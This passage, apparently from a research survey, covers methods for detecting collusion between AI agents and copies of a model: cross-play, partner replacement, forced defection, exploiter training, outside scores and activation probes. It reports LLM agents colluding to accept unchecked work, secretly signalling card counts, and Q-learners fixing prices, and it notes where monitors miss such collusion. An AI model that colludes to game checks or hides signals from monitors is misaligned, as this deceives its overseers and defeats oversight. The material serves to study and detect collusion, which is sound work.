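Runs that start from the same language model can also share conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, the policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a cooperative cooking game had gaps of at most 7 points on five of six layouts and 37 points on the sixth. Ordinary self-play produced gaps of 136 to 226 points. The policies also worked well with those written by models from other developers, so a single model's habits don't fully explain the small gaps. The paper treats a high cross-play score as necessary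 but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

However, language models don't always coordinate well with copies of themselves. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), players coordinated worse when told that the same model filled both roles. Renaming the actions also changed what they did. Tan and colleagues found that copies colluded more when the prompt described the other players as copies. A researcher should therefore keep the description of the partner the same in both halves of a cross-play test.

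The choice of test cases can also inflate the gap. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) measures whether a receiver can decode a sender's message. In its comparison between models, pairs of the same model score 100% by construction, while mixed pairs score between 53% and 83% in the results it reports with Gemini 3.1 Pro or gpt-oss-120b as the sender. The mixed scores show that some ways of coordinating carry over between models, but their distance from 100% is a biased estimate of the gap. The same problem arises if a developer keeps the training runs that score highest against a copy and then measures the gap on those runs.

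With three or more players, the researcher also has to decide how many to replace. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that three Hanabi policies from three different runs coordinated less well than two copies of one policy playing with one from another run. To test whether two copies collude against a third player, it makes more sense to keep the third player fixed and replace one of the copies.

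### Joint results and individual behaviour

In a symmetric constant-sum game, the average score is the same in every pairing, so the gap in average scores between pairings is always zero. A researcher has to compare something else, such as how often the players draw.

A gap in draws can arise even if neither policy cares who its partner is. Suppose one run of the draw-bonus game produces a policy that plays safe 90% of the time, and another produces one that plays safe 30% of the time. Copies of the first draw 81% of their games and copies of the second draw 9%, an average of 45%. When the two policies meet, they draw 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. In general, two policies that play safe with fixed probabilities p and q have a gap of

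(p² + q²)/2 − pq = (p − q)²/2.

This quantity is positive whenever the policies differ, so to find out whether a policy treats its copy differently, the researcher should measure how often that policy itself plays safe with each partner.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, replaced the partners of pricing agents that had learned to collude. They trained pairs of Q-learners in a market based on that of Calvano and colleagues. The trained pairs' average profit gain was between 70% and 87%. They then froze the policies and paired agents from runs that differed only in their random seed. Average profits fell to about the equilibrium level and stayed there.

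The agents had adapted too closely to their training partners. Two pairs might charge the same high price but respond differently to other prices, so two agents taken from different pairs could end up in a pattern that neither had learned to leave. When the agents could keep learning, they returned to fairly high prices, but only after a very long time.

This result is only partly reassuring, because two copies of a model that meet after training are still the partners they trained with, and their customers would still pay the higher price. Eschenbaum and colleagues also made collusion survive a change of partner. They let each agent see only its own last price, which forced it to learn simpler patterns. In markets with higher production costs, prices then stayed high with new partners. These agents couldn't have been punishing a rival's price cuts, because they couldn't see them.

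*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows why measuring each agent separately matters. The experiment uses Shi and colleagues' checking game, in which agents earn more by accepting each other's work without the evidence that the rules require. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs' conversations after the second episode in which both agents accepted, then resumed each conversation under different conditions. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory and left its partner's intact.

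| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped: new agent accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues: collusion returns within five episodes | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The same, but with both agents replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

With the reward stopped, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted fell to zero, but only because the newcomer refused. The remaining agent usually kept accepting. The fall therefore does not show by itself that the collusion depended on the original partner. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

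Most pairs kept colluding after a notice that the reward had stopped, but wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, so the habit was in the record of the conversation. It may be less persistent than these results suggest, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. A habit learned in self-play would be in the weights, so a copy with an empty memory would still have it. A test for such a habit should therefore replace the partner with a model that has different weights, such as the model before self-play.

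### Why the training run is the unit

Suppose copies draw 50% of 1,000 games and policies from different runs draw 42% of 1,000. If all the games were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58/1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The difference of 0.08 would be about 3.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000.

Now suppose the games come from 10 training runs, with 100 games of each kind per run, and each run has its own partner run that appears nowhere else. The average gap is still 0.08, but it varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is then 0.15/√10 ≈ 0.047, and t is about 1.7, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with 10 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 19 percentage points.

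The second calculation is the right one for a claim about the training method. All the games from one run use the same weights, so any odd habit learned in that run will affect all of them. Playing more games measures the habit more precisely but provides no information about what another run would learn. Even with unlimited games from these 10 runs, t would rise only to about 1.9. The researcher would need about 30 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. If the question is only whether one finished model behaves differently with one partner, games are the right unit.

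In Cahyono's experiment, for example, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded after the reward stopped in 78% of episodes when nobody told them it had stopped and in 56% when a notice did. If the roughly 73 episodes in each condition were independent, the difference would be about 2.9 standard errors. Cahyono instead compared the two conditions within each saved conversation and found a p-value of 0.11. That test ignores the size of each difference, so it may miss a real effect, but it avoids treating repeated behavior from one conversation as independent evidence.

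In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual cross-play practice of pairing every run with every other makes the results dependent on one another. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and one bad run affects nine of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing when they calculate standard errors. The average over all 45 pairs is still a reasonable estimate of the gap, but a researcher can't treat the pairs as 45 independent observations.

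In the same study, cross-play scores tended to form clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. In one set of eight runs, three policies were clearly weaker than the rest. A researcher with only two or three runs could easily miss such a cluster or mistake it for the normal result. Changing details of the training program mattered less. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between runs of the same program and 4.85 between runs of different versions. The study covered only one game and one training method.

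### Forcing a defection

Replacing the partner can't expose a threat that policies from every run respond to in the same way. Two Pavlov policies from separate runs cooperate with each other as they do with their own copies, so they have no cross-play gap. But if a researcher makes one of them attack, both attack in the next game and then return to safe play. Calvano and colleagues used the same kind of test in markets by forcing price cuts.

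Sivachandran and Paleja measure the response by total variation distance. This compares the probability of each move a after the partner has defected with its probability after the partner has cooperated:

TV = ½ × the sum over a of |π(a | defection) − π(a | cooperation)|.

The distance is 0 if the player behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if, like Pavlov, it never chooses the same move in both.

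For two players, the paper proves that if a threat sustains cooperation, the distance must be at least

(1 − γ)Δ / (r_max − r_min),

where Δ is the total discounted loss from the punishment and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest payoffs. If the partner's behaviour changes by only a small distance, each round of punishment can cost the defector only that distance times the range of payoffs. The total over all later rounds is limited too, because later rounds count for less. A punishment that is large enough to deter defection therefore requires a visible change in behaviour.

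In the draw-bonus game, payoffs range from 0.35 to 0.65. At a discount factor of 1/2, Pavlov's punishment lowers the defector's payoff by 0.05, which exactly cancels the gain from attacking. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.05/0.30, or about 0.083. Pavlov's distance is far above this bound, but a milder and longer punishment could come closer to it. At a discount factor of 0.95, a punishment that lowers the defector's payoff by 0.05 in total could have a distance of only 0.0083.

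Smaller distances take many more games to detect. If the player chooses each move about half the time, detecting a distance of 0.083 at three standard errors takes about 650 games with a forced defection and 650 without. A distance of 0.0083 takes about 65,000 of each. Running that many is feasible for short games between small policies but could take a lot of compute for long conversations between language models.

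Forcing a known defection avoids most of the labelling errors that can arise in a search of old records. In a complex game, an investigator may not know which moves count as defections. Sivachandran and Paleja show that if up to a fraction α of the moves in each category are mislabelled, the bound falls by 2α. With a bound of 0.083, an error rate of just over 4% removes the guarantee.

A change in behaviour doesn't prove punishment, though. In Hanabi, a forced hint changes the partner's next move because the partner uses the information. The response to the forced price cuts doesn't prove punishment by itself either. The researcher should therefore also force some unexpected but harmless moves, and check whether the partner's response to defection makes it unprofitable.

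The test also misses players that collude unconditionally. Two policies that always play safe have a distance of zero, as do two that always attack. The bound covers only cooperation that depends on threats.

### Training an exploiter

A researcher can test whether deviating from a policy is profitable by freezing the policy and training a new one to earn as much as possible against it. The difference between what this exploiter earns and what a copy would have earned estimates the policy's exploitability. The true value may be higher, because the exploiter may not find the best response. The adversaries that beat KataGo exploited weaknesses that ordinary opponents had missed.

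In the draw-bonus game, an exploiter learns to attack a policy that always plays safe and gains 0.05 per game. Constant attack against Pavlov earns 0.65 and 0.5 in alternate games. Over a long match this averages 0.575, less than the 0.6 that a copy earns by cooperating. A Pavlov pair therefore has no exploitability when the discount factor is at least 1/2. The exploiter needs to train on matches as long as those used to train the original policy. If it played only single games, it would gain 0.05 against Pavlov too, and the researcher would miss Pavlov's threat to retaliate.

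The researcher can expose Pavlov by changing the exploiter's reward to what the designer intended. If a draw is worth only 0.5 to the exploiter, an exploiter that always attacks gains 0.075 per game against Pavlov, 0.15 against a policy that always plays safe, and nothing against a policy that always attacks. The researcher should keep the frozen policy's inputs the same so that it behaves as it did in training.

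Training an exploiter doesn't reveal private conventions in a cooperative game, because the best response to a convention is to follow it. MacQueen and Wright trained 30 policies by self-play on a tiny version of Hanabi. Policies that had learned different conventions failed to coordinate, although none could have scored higher with its own copy by breaking its convention.

### Comparing the reward with an outside score

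The remaining test changes only how the researcher scores the players. At regular points in training, the researcher compares the training reward with a grounded reward for the same games. If the training reward rises and the grounded reward doesn't, the model is learning to collect reward without the intended skill. In the draw-bonus game, two safe players earn 0.6 each in training but only 0.5 if the researcher counts a draw as half a win. Pu and colleagues apply the same test to a model that grades itself by measuring the gap between agreement and correctness.

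When a grounded check is impractical to run on every case, the researcher can plant cases with a known answer. After telling colluding agents that complete logs would now fit in their messages, Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for two of the models and 2 of 45 for the third, about as rarely as agents with no history of collusion. So the agents could still check work properly, and did so once the rules made it possible.

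Here too, the strength of the evidence depends on the unit of analysis. If the 45 cases were independent, finding no errors would rule out an error rate above about 6% with 95% confidence. But they came from 15 conversations, and if each conversation counts only once, the limit is about 18%.

An outside score doesn't show how the model obtained the extra reward. A single player might have found a flaw in the judge that it can exploit without its copy's help. Pairing the trained policy with the model from before self-play can help distinguish this from collusion. If the trained policy still receives the extra reward, it doesn't need a cooperative copy to get it.

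### How the tests apply to four cases

The table shows the expected results for a Pavlov pair in the draw-bonus game with a discount factor of at least 1/2, a private convention in a cooperative game such as the lever game, a shared blind spot in a game such as Go, and samples rewarded for agreeing on a wrong answer. It assumes that the runs have the same blind spot and make the same mistake.

| | Cross-play gap | Forced deviation | Trained exploiter | Outside score |
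|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov pair | None with other Pavlov policies | One round of punishment | No gain | Lower than training reward |
| Private convention | Gap | No punishment | No gain | Same as training reward |
| Shared blind spot | None | No punishment | Gain | Same as training reward |
| Rewarded agreement | None | No punishment | No gain | Lower than training reward |

Rewarded agreement is the hardest case to detect without an outside score. Each sample answers without seeing the others, so the others don't react when one is forced to give the correct answer. An exploiter that faces 15 samples with the same wrong answer earns most by giving that answer too. Cross-play shows no gap if both runs started from the same model and strengthened the same mistake. If they settled on different mistakes, cross-play would show a gap, but it would look like the result of a private convention.

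An exploiter's gain can come from either a blind spot or spurious collusion, and we can use the outside score to tell which. Two policies that collude by always playing safe receive more in training than the designer intended, but a shared blind spot in Go doesn't have this effect because a win is still a real win.

### Reading the models' activations

A researcher with access to a model's weights can also look for collusion in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to do this. Their probes use a weighted sum of activations to score how much each agent resembles a known colluder.

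The training examples came from 50 scenarios in which four agents discussed a decision and voted. In half the runs, the researchers told two agents to secretly steer the vote. They tried five ways of combining information from the four agents. One took the highest individual score, another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, and a third measured how similar the agents' activations were.

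Accuracy here is the probability that a colluding run scores higher than an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On all four models, the best method reached 1.00 on voting scenarios from subject areas the probe had not trained on. It reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack task in which one agent counted cards and secretly signalled the count to a partner. Each signalling code was new, and a language model reading the transcripts without examples couldn't separate the colluding games from the honest ones.

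The probes were less reliable in six other kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews and manipulated stock prices. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding runs. That figure is imprecise because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.8%. The best method also varied between models and tasks, so a method chosen in advance would probably score below the highest reported results.

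Collusion that nobody had instructed was even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues applied the probes to 480 episodes of Shi and colleagues' checking game, and at least one agent had accepted work improperly in 229 of them. The best method scored 0.73, the next scored 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. The probes may have learned to recognise agents following secret instructions, which these agents didn't have.

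Copies trained by self-play don't have such instructions either. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion requires the agents to have communicated or observed each other's past actions, so it excludes two copies that make the same collusive choice on their first move. A researcher could instead train a probe on policies already found to collude in the behavioural tests, but the weak results on uninstructed collusion suggest that the probe might not work in a different game.
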